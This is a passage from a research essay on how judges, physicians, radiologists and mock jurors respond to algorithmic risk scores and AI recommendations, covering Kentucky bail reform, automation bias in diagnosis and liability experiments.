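The crisis-line experiment appears to have no published replication. The closest later study of health workers that holds the advice constant suggests the opposite. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan screenshots of chatbot answers worded in four ways. One was neutral, one cited what most local health workers do, one told a story about a named or nearby colleague, and one spoke for the state health department in formal, directive language. Half of the answers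 were wrong, and the workers said whether they would follow each one.

They liked the storytelling voice best and the health department's voice least. But they often trusted the stories even when the advice was wrong, while the health department's voice made them pause, check and resist advice that seemed inconsistent. The contrast was sharper in difficult situations, such as when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility and her family objects.

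The more directive voice led to less misplaced trust, whereas Adam and colleagues found that more directive wording led people to follow a biased model. The studies may be compatible, because Wadhwa and colleagues changed the apparent source of the advice along with its wording. A worker who reads that the health department tells her to stop persuading the family can compare this with her training, but she can't check a story about a colleague who stopped. The neutral voice also used a plain imperative in this example ("stop persuading them"), so the four voices don't run in order from descriptive to directive. With 244 decisions in total, each voice got only about 30 responses to wrong advice.

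A commanding tone may matter less than a named action. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, asked online participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, using an AI risk score and an explanation. Participants read the explanation first in a neutral tone and then in another, such as an authoritative one. In this task, the effect of tone depended on the reader, and age and personality were among the attributes the researchers examined. The participants were not judges or probation officers, and even the authoritative version only explained a score.

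### Recommendations that improved decisions

Other recent experiments with professionals vary the content of the advice as well as its form, so they can't isolate the effect of wording. They do measure whether decisions were good, and the results for recommendations are fairly good.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had rated every option beforehand. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, others two or three options to consider, and others one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice. In an earlier interview study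 from the same project, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians thought that descriptive cues, such as a note of a patient's unusual features, could help them reassess hard cases.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3 per cent of the time, against 47.9 per cent for those who saw options to consider and 42.9 per cent for those who saw options to avoid. Only the difference between 56.3 and 42.9 was statistically significant, and no format differed significantly from the 47.1 per cent physicians achieved without AI. The 56.3 per cent is remarkable because physicians who always followed the recommendations would have chosen one of the best treatments only 31.8 per cent of the time.

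The recommendations still influenced the physicians, who chose the recommended treatment in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided physicians. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was bad, which agrees with the crisis-line experiment. But when the advice was bad, physicians often settled on a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the recommended amount of fluid and changing the drugs. Neighbouring treatments were far more often among the best choices than treatments further from the recommendation. Adam and colleagues gave their participants only two options, so anyone who was partly persuaded could not compromise. Their experiment may therefore overstate the danger of recommendations for decisions that allow a compromise.

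"Avoid these treatments" is also a directive, and physicians followed it even when the advice was poor. In those cases, they chose the treatments on the list only 4.1 per cent of the time, against 15.5 per cent without AI, even though the list could include good ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation helped because its simplicity left physicians more attention for the patient. One physician spent longer on the cases because using the AI felt like being watched and judged.

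A smaller experiment on the care of injured children suggests something similar. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma staff decided under time pressure whether patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display that summarised the patient's findings did not significantly improve their decisions compared with no AI support (odds ratio 1.26). A display that also gave risk estimates and recommendations did (1.80), even though a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. However, the two displays did not differ significantly, and about a third of the time participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

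Purely informative material can also impair professionals' judgement. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with a language model's help. Physicians who had first answered correctly resisted the model's wrong advice 92 per cent of the time when it had no supporting citation, but 35 per cent of the time when it had one. A citation may be very persuasive even though it contains no instruction, although the cited and uncited advice may have differed in other ways.

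Tentative advice can be persuasive too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed a wrong top entry 63 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw a wrong diagnosis in the model's standard answer. The list also contained more information, so the study does not isolate the effect of hedging. None of these experiments tested professionals with confident and hedged versions of the same advice.

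They also leave out the social and legal pressure that some of the trauma staff expected to matter in a real hospital. Participants told Mastrianni and colleagues that ignoring a recommendation could make coworkers distrust them or expose them to legal trouble. One surgical resident said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Deciding not to transfuse would look like a refusal if the AI had displayed a recommendation to do so, but the resident would have some room to explain that decision if the AI had only flagged bleeding.

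## Bail in Kentucky: a risk score before and after a recommendation was added

Bail judges in Kentucky decide real cases, whereas the trauma staff who worried about ignoring an AI's recommendation were imagining a real emergency. The judges may lose an election if someone they release commits a serious crime. Between 2011 and 2013, a new law added a recommendation to the risk score they used, but the score's calculation did not change. Albright could therefore estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from the effect of the prediction.

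Bail sets the conditions on which a person leaves jail between arrest and trial. A judge can require money, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. McKay gives the example of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

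### Twelve questions and a phone call

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment was a checklist, not a machine-learning system. The state's pretrial service fitted a statistical model to past cases and turned the result into twelve yes-or-no questions, and an officer could add up the points by hand.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
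| No verified local address for the past year | 2 |
| Missed court date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Missed court date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for violent crime | 1 |
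| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Someone with a pending case, an earlier misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug abuse and no verified address would score 13, which is moderate. An earlier felony conviction would raise the same person's score to 14, which is high.

Within 24 hours of a defendant's booking into jail, an officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The defendant was not on the call, no prosecutor had reviewed the charge, and the judge decided on bail within minutes. The officer told the judge the defendant's risk level but not the points behind it. Until June 2011, the officer could choose to leave out the risk level.

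House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which complicates the analysis.

Judges could reject both the "moderate risk" rating and the recommendation now attached to it. The recommendation was for release without money bail in 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that recommending release for scores below 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice, but the legislature recommended it for scores below 14. Kentucky's jails were filling up, and legislators wanted to release more people.

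### Why a recommendation might matter to a judge who knows the score

The judge in Albright's model worries only about how a decision will look. Misconduct (missing court or getting arrested again) embarrasses a judge who released the defendant without money bail. If a defendant posts bail and then commits a crime, the judge's strictness looks right. Money bail can therefore look wrong only when it leads to detention. Needless detention is much harder to notice than a mistaken release, because nobody can find out whether a person in jail would have behaved well outside it.

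Let D be the cost to the judge of detaining someone and M the cost of a visible mistake. Let d be the probability that money bail leads to detention, and m the probability of misconduct after release without it. Money bail then has an expected cost of d × D, and release has an expected cost of m × M. The judge sets money bail when d × D is smaller than m × M, which is the same as saying

D / M < m / d.

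Suppose a judge faces a penalty of 1 for detaining a defendant and 10 for a visible mistake, and half of the defendants who have to post money stay in jail. The judge will require money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 5 per cent (0.5 × 1 ÷ 10). The legislature then recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, which halves the penalty for the mistake to 5. The threshold rises to 10 per cent. A defendant with a risk of 8 per cent would have had to post money before and now goes home, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

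Albright uses the model to compare two explanations of how recommendations affect judges' decisions. If recommendations only pass on predictions, the new law should have changed nothing, because judges already knew which defendants were at low or moderate risk. If recommendations make the consequences of a mistake less serious for judges, release without money bail should have become more common for these defendants and stayed as common as before for high-risk defendants.

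The recommendation may have given judges new information. As Albright notes, the levels only rank defendants, so a judge who hears "moderate" does not know whether the risk is 5 per cent or 25. From a recommendation to release such people, the judge could infer that legislators consider their risk fairly low. Judges might also follow a recommendation out of respect for a statute, or because agreeing takes less effort than giving a reason. Any of these would produce more lenient decisions, so more leniency would not by itself show that judges were avoiding blame.

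### What happened at the cut-off

Albright analysed first bail decisions from 18 March 2011, when Kentucky last adjusted the points, to 30 June 2013, just before it replaced the checklist. She describes about 131,000 cases, although her main regression lists 142,466. The new law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. She excluded those offences because otherwise the people in jail before and after the law might have differed.

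High-risk defendants never received a recommendation, so their cases indicate what would have happened without one. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, a rise of about half from their starting rate of 31 per cent. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13, by 14.8 percentage points from about 60 per cent for defendants with a score of 0, and by 10.1 percentage points from about 18 per cent for those with a score of 13.

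Some of this rise may have come from the prediction, because judges who had previously decided without the risk level now had to consider it. To separate this effect from that of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of each cut-off. People with 13 and 14 points are very similar, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation in their favour. The two groups also had different labels, and those with 14 points were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. These differences existed before the law too, so subtracting the earlier gap between the groups from the later one should remove their effect.

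| Cut-off | What differs across it | Gap in lenient decisions before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 points | Moderate or high label, earlier felonies and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 5 and 6 points | Low or moderate label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The gap at the upper cut-off grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points, so the increase equals about 40 per cent of that rate.

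The lower cut-off helps show how often judges used the levels before they had to, because defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation and only the label changed. If the judges who began using levels in June 2011 responded to them as other judges did, judges had already used the levels in 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or about 80 per cent, of cases. The label was therefore new in the other 20 per cent, so Albright subtracts a fifth of the label's effect from the 6.2 points. The moderate or high label had an effect of at most 8.1 points, because 80 per cent of that would account for the whole 6.5-point gap before the law. This leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, a rise of 30 to 40 per cent.

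The estimate of 80 per cent is the weak point, because Albright had less than three months of cases from before the law and the growth in the gap at the lower cut-off was not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only half of the earlier cases, the same formula would give a lower bound of about zero for the recommendation's effect.

In another check, which does not depend on that estimate, she looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points and whom any judge would recognise as low risk. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Judges could have learned very little about these defendants from a label, so the recommendation itself probably affected their cases.

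Albright estimated the effect for cases near the cut-off at 50 per cent in her March 2024 draft and 40 per cent in another version from that year. Her newer abstract keeps the range of 30 to 40 per cent but describes the cause more broadly. In the early draft, she attributed the effect to the "reputational cover" the recommendation gave judges, while in the newer abstract she refers to the cost of certain decisions and to judges' preferences. The broader wording suits the evidence better, because court records don't show whether judges worried about their reputations. In December 2025, Albright listed the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

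Some anecdotes support the blame explanation. Albright cites reports that New York judges routinely told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over low bail for a defendant who later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

### More lenient bail, few extra releases

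Other research suggests the same law was far less successful. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Instead it rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law.

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* reaches a similar conclusion from more than a million Kentucky cases. The law changed bail setting significantly but increased releases only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, close to Albright's estimate. The figures differ mostly because Albright counts decisions not to require money, while the small figure counts people who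 left jail.

Before the law, judges released about 31 in 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but 63 in 100 got out in total. So about 32 of the other 69 must have got out despite a money requirement. After the law, judges spared about 15 more defendants per 100 from money bail. If those 15 had been typical of the 69, there would have been about eight more releases. There were only four, which suggests that judges mostly spared people who would have paid anyway, or that they became stricter with others. The calculation is rough because the studies use different samples, but it shows how a recommendation can change many bail decisions without leading to many more releases.

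Stevenson found that the extra releases also led to more missed court dates and more crimes before trial. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends between regions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing research on judges' resistance to risk scores, states that the Kentucky tool widened racial disparities in release. Both findings could be right if judges followed the recommendation more readily in regions with mostly white defendants. The statewide gap would then have grown even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently.

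Stevenson and Doleac found that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to 37 per cent of the defendants for whom the law recommended it. Some judges granted it to more than 70 per cent and others almost never did, so the recommendation was far from binding in practice.

A recommendation can strongly influence judges even if they often override it. Suppose a judge used to release 25 of every 100 such defendants without money bail and now releases 37. She overrides the recommendation in the other 63 cases, but it has increased her lenient decisions by almost half. Measuring this influence requires an estimate of what judges would have done without the recommendation, which Albright gets from the high-risk cases.

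Virginia's judges seem to have responded even less to a score used in sentencing. The state adopted the score in 2002 to pick out the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders, so that judges could give them probation, community sanctions or a shorter term. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the median judge followed the recommendation for about 40 per cent of these offenders, and the overall share of eligible offenders who received a lighter sanction went from 34 to 33 per cent. Some judges may have wanted to follow the recommendation but had few alternatives to jail in their area. Courts have since set limits on the use of scores in sentencing, in cases such as *State v. Loomis*.

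Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the resistance to how states choose judges. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but never notice the harmless people in jail. Stevenson and Doleac thought a risk score could in theory protect lenient judges from political blame, the effect Albright later looked for. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors championed the reform, the jail population fell sharply after the state introduced a risk score. But New Jersey changed its bail system in many ways at once, so its experience cannot show how much the score or the recommendation contributed.

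### Whether judges have good reasons to override

An override is hard to assess because, if a judge detains someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for this problem and applied them to bail decisions. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

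This casts some doubt on the claim that people weigh advisory outputs as evidence. Judges hear details by telephone that no checklist includes, such as the police account of what happened. If they weighed these details well against the score, they should override it mainly for defendants whose risk it had misjudged.

A judge who overrides the recommendation may also be applying a stricter threshold for release, and measuring predictive accuracy cannot show that the threshold is wrong. But a judge who applied a stricter threshold consistently would require money bail from the riskiest defendants among those recommended for release, while random overrides would fall on defendants regardless of their risk.

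Elections are another way to test what judges respond to, because an approaching vote gives them no information about a defendant's risk. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

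That pattern fits Albright's idea that judges risk more blame when they depart from a harsh recommendation. It also fits a simpler explanation, that judges become harsher before elections. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges give harsher sentences as re-election approaches, and a harsher judge will follow more recommendations to detain whether or not she pays more attention to them. Recommendations to release could help distinguish the two explanations. Judges who wanted protection from blame might follow those more often before an election too, whereas judges who had only become harsher would follow them less.

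Judges' accounts suggest that they use risk scores partly to defend decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who cited the scores selectively to justify punitive measures. They were under pressure to get through many cases with few resources, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and withstand public scrutiny. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports detention is using it to justify her decision to others, rather than treating it as evidence or an order.

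### When the recommendation changes the stakes

Albright describes a theoretical paper by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), in which a recommendation may directly change what a decision-maker prefers as well as what she believes. The same outcome can be worse for her if she reached it by going against the recommendation.

Without a recommendation, the invented judge requires money bail when the risk is above 5 per cent. A recommendation to release raises her threshold to 10 per cent. If a recommendation to require money makes a visible mistake twice as bad for her, 20 instead of 10, because everyone will know that she ignored a warning, her threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. She would then let a defendant with a 4 per cent risk go home if she had no recommendation, but would require money if the software recommended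 it, even though she accepts the same prediction in both cases.

Whoever writes the recommendations can use this effect deliberately. Legislators who think judges worry too much about mistaken releases can recommend release to offset that caution. Albright, citing McLaughlin and Spiess, notes that recommendations may bring a decision-maker's incentives closer to society's aims when the two disagree about how serious errors are. That depends on whether the designer has better aims than the judge, and a designer who wants more people detained can use the same method.

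Recommendations may also have affected immigration detention decisions at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Albright reports that David Hausman, in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2024), found that ICE's release rate fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release from its risk tool. The fall was similar in size to the rise in Kentucky. But ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so officers may have detained more people partly because the tool rated them as riskier.

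Older evidence comes from sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishments based on the offence and the offender's record. Albright cites 2012 work by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl on cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommendation. With other features of the case held constant, recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentence, which the correct facts about the offender can't explain. The finding does not prove that judges feared blame for departing from the recommendation, because a judge who did not notice the mistake may have taken the figure as information about what the offence deserved.

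### Release without a judge's decision

Kentucky later allowed some defendants to be released on the basis of a score, without a judge's decision. Adams Attorneys' *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Availability of Pretrial Release* describes the state's Administrative Release Program, which uses a newer checklist with scores from 2 to 12. Defendants who score 7 or less qualify for automatic release if they face only non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours or lesser violations. If a defendant does not qualify for this kind of early release, staff take the case to a judge, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*.

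The output is binding for those who do qualify. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that automatic release of low-level arrestees cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points.

These figures cannot be compared directly with those for the 2011 recommendation, which also covered people facing felony charges. But the automatic rule avoids both obstacles that limited the recommendation. Because these cases never reach a judge, she cannot return to old habits in them and has no decision to defend if the defendant misses court. But she also cannot stop a release when the police report contains a warning that the checklist does not cover.

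## Reading scans with AI: how doctors and juries treat advice

Kentucky's automatic releases took the judge out of the decision, but hospitals have mostly kept the radiologist, the doctor who interprets X-rays and other scans. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the AI tools US regulators approve for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than work alone. The software marks a suspicious spot or gives a probability of disease. A radiologist then examines the scan, signs a report and is responsible for any mistake in it.

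*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a workflow for brain scans after an injury in which a resident (a doctor in training) drafts a report and a senior radiologist checks it. During the day and evening shifts, both can see the AI's result immediately. After midnight, the resident drafts the report without it, and the senior radiologist takes it into account the next morning. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so a patient's lawyer could later find a mark that the radiologist dismissed. In a survey of European radiologists cited in the same article, 41 per cent said the radiologist alone should be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm, and another 41 per cent said the radiologist and the manufacturer should be responsible together.

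An AI's mark around a possible bleed is an advisory assertion. A radiologist can err by accepting a false mark or dismissing a correct one. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn of both errors, and experiments have found both.

### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the breast looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

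*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI marks. The table shows how readers did when the AI was wrong. The two experiments may have used different definitions of experience.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion wrong | Aneurysm scans rated normal: no AI | Same scans rated normal: false AI mark |
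|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare reading with right and wrong AI suggestions, not reading with and without AI. Part of the fall may therefore come from losing the help of a right suggestion. A tool that was wrong for 12 of 40 patients would also be unusually bad.

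Someone who knows that a tool is right nine times in ten, and trusts it exactly that much, will still follow it into some mistakes, and this is not automation bias. The aneurysm experiment comes closer to showing bias. Without marks, the inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans normal, so they could evidently see that many of the scans were normal, but with false marks they called only 7 of the same 30 normal. Each experience group contributed only 30 readings under each condition, so I would not conclude that long experience makes a reader immune to automation bias.

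An experiment with lay people hints at how such errors come about. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had participants sort images of invented tissue samples with the help of a fictitious AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. Participants copied its errors and kept making them once they no longer had its help. People who were merely obeying the AI's labels would have had no reason to continue, so the participants seem to have taken the labels as information about the disease, although habit could also explain why the errors persisted.

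The most recent trials use large language models, which offer a diagnosis in prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70 per cent did. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. Patel, in a newsletter about the trial, writes that the errors affected three of the six cases, and that this group averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9 per cent for the group given error-free suggestions. The accuracy of first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points lower in the group given errors.

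These doctors had trained for the task and could ignore ChatGPT, but its errors still affected their answers. Warnings may help more than training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. As a warning, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly better than that of doctors who saw the advice alone. However, the rating was the average verdict of three other language models, so the doctors may just have trusted those models instead of ChatGPT.

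### Ignoring right advice

Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays remotely, as many do in their ordinary work. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probabilities for various diseases, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each answer with the combined opinion of five specialists, because most chest diseases have no definitive test.

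The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Their answers improved when the AI was very confident but got worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In a simplified form,

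odds after seeing the AI = own odds × L^w,

where L is the factor by which the AI's prediction ought to change the odds, and w is the weight the radiologist gives it. The correct weight is 1. A higher weight is what Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias, and a lower one is automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 6. Her estimate should rise to odds of 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. If she gives the AI half the weight it deserves, her estimate rises only to about 38 per cent.

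That error alone could not explain the results, because giving good evidence half its proper weight is still better than not having it. In the model, the radiologist's second error is to forget that she and the AI are looking at the same X-ray. If both are relying on the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds little new information and perhaps should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 27 per cent. If she treats it as an independent opinion, she multiplies her odds by 6 and gets 60 per cent. Even at half weight she gets 38 per cent, which is too high.

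The best-fitting model includes both errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases would be better handled by either the radiologist or the AI alone than by a radiologist with AI help. A later experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people give AI advice too little weight.

The radiologists did weigh the predictions as evidence, consistent with the claim that people treat advisory outputs this way, but they got the weights wrong. The mammogram and chest X-ray experiments can both be right, because any weight above zero pulls a reader towards the wrong answer when the AI is wrong. Doctors can therefore trust a system too little overall and still make mistakes by following it. The designs also differed. Dratsch and colleagues gave readers a definite category after ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas Agarwal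 and colleagues gave them a probability and left them to interpret it.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, measured how often radiologists follow AI at work, which neither experiment shows. They tracked more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The hospitals' nearly 400 radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive findings and 97 per cent of its negative ones. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the positive findings at first and 12 per cent by the second year. Patient mortality did not change.

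The agreement rate overstates how much the software influenced radiologists, since they would have found many of these embolisms anyway. The fall in rejections is also hard to interpret. The radiologists may have learned that the software was good, stopped checking it so carefully, or become more worried about having a rejected finding on file. Some still rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

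### How mock jurors judge the doctor

When a patient sues a doctor in the United States, a jury often decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested a common fear among legal scholars, that doctors who follow unusual AI advice will be more likely to lose in court. They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356, excluding most of the others because they had failed comprehension checks.

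Each participant read that an AI system had recommended a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

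Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the German doctors in the study represented the experts whose opinions often settle cases.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
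|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07, but the confidence intervals imply 6.07.)

Tobia and colleagues had set out four possible patterns, in which jurors reward doctors for following the AI, for giving standard care, for both, or for neither. The 2020 ratings closely fit "both". Doctors who followed the AI's recommendation scored 1.22 points higher, whether they gave the standard dose (5.77 against 4.55) or the non-standard one (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose made a smaller difference, 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI.

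The same calculation for the 2023 US sample gives 0.42 points for agreeing with the AI and 0.29 for standard care. Attitudes may have changed, but Tacconelli and colleagues also worded the question slightly differently. In all four samples, participants rated doctors who rejected standard advice lower than those who accepted it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants in the three later samples rated accepting and rejecting it almost equally. A doctor who doubts unusual advice therefore gains little legal protection by either following or rejecting it.

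The lowest average in the table is 3.87, close to the middle of the scale, so jurors hardly regarded disagreement with the AI as outrageous. The design also skews the comparison, because the advice was wrong whenever doctors accepted it and right whenever they rejected it. Doctors who prevent harm by rejecting bad advice never appear in such experiments or in malpractice court.

Radiologists face a slightly different problem, since they are usually accused of missing something. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied this kind of case in a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had also missed the problem, and whether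 participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

In the brain case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that this difference was not significant. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient. The AI's disagreement therefore hurt the radiologist's defence much more than its agreement helped, if it helped at all.

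Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned what share of its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein says people who knew that the AI makes mistakes also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

The same group then varied whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent thought he had failed in his duty of care if he had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53 per cent if he had also read it beforehand. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so many participants evidently cared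 whether he had formed his own opinion. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the problem.

### Whether the fear of blame makes a flag binding

A radiologist who thinks an AI flag is false can sign the scan off as normal or order another test to be safe. The patient bears most of the inconvenience of the test. If she signs off the scan and the flag was right, her mistake looks worse because she went against a warning, much as in Albright's model of bail judges. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, describes the lesson for doctors: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

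If that fear is strong enough, the flag "possible bleed" would be binding in practice. It would have the same effect as the instruction "order another test", even though it names no action and nobody has to obey it. The pressure would apply only when the AI flags something, because a radiologist who finds a bleed that the AI missed has nothing to explain.

The results suggest this but do not show it. In the experiments, individual mock jurors penalised some dismissals of AI advice after reading a short written scenario. They heard no rival expert witnesses and, as far as the published accounts show, did not deliberate together. Most real claims settle, although lawyers on both sides presumably bargain with the likely verdict in mind.

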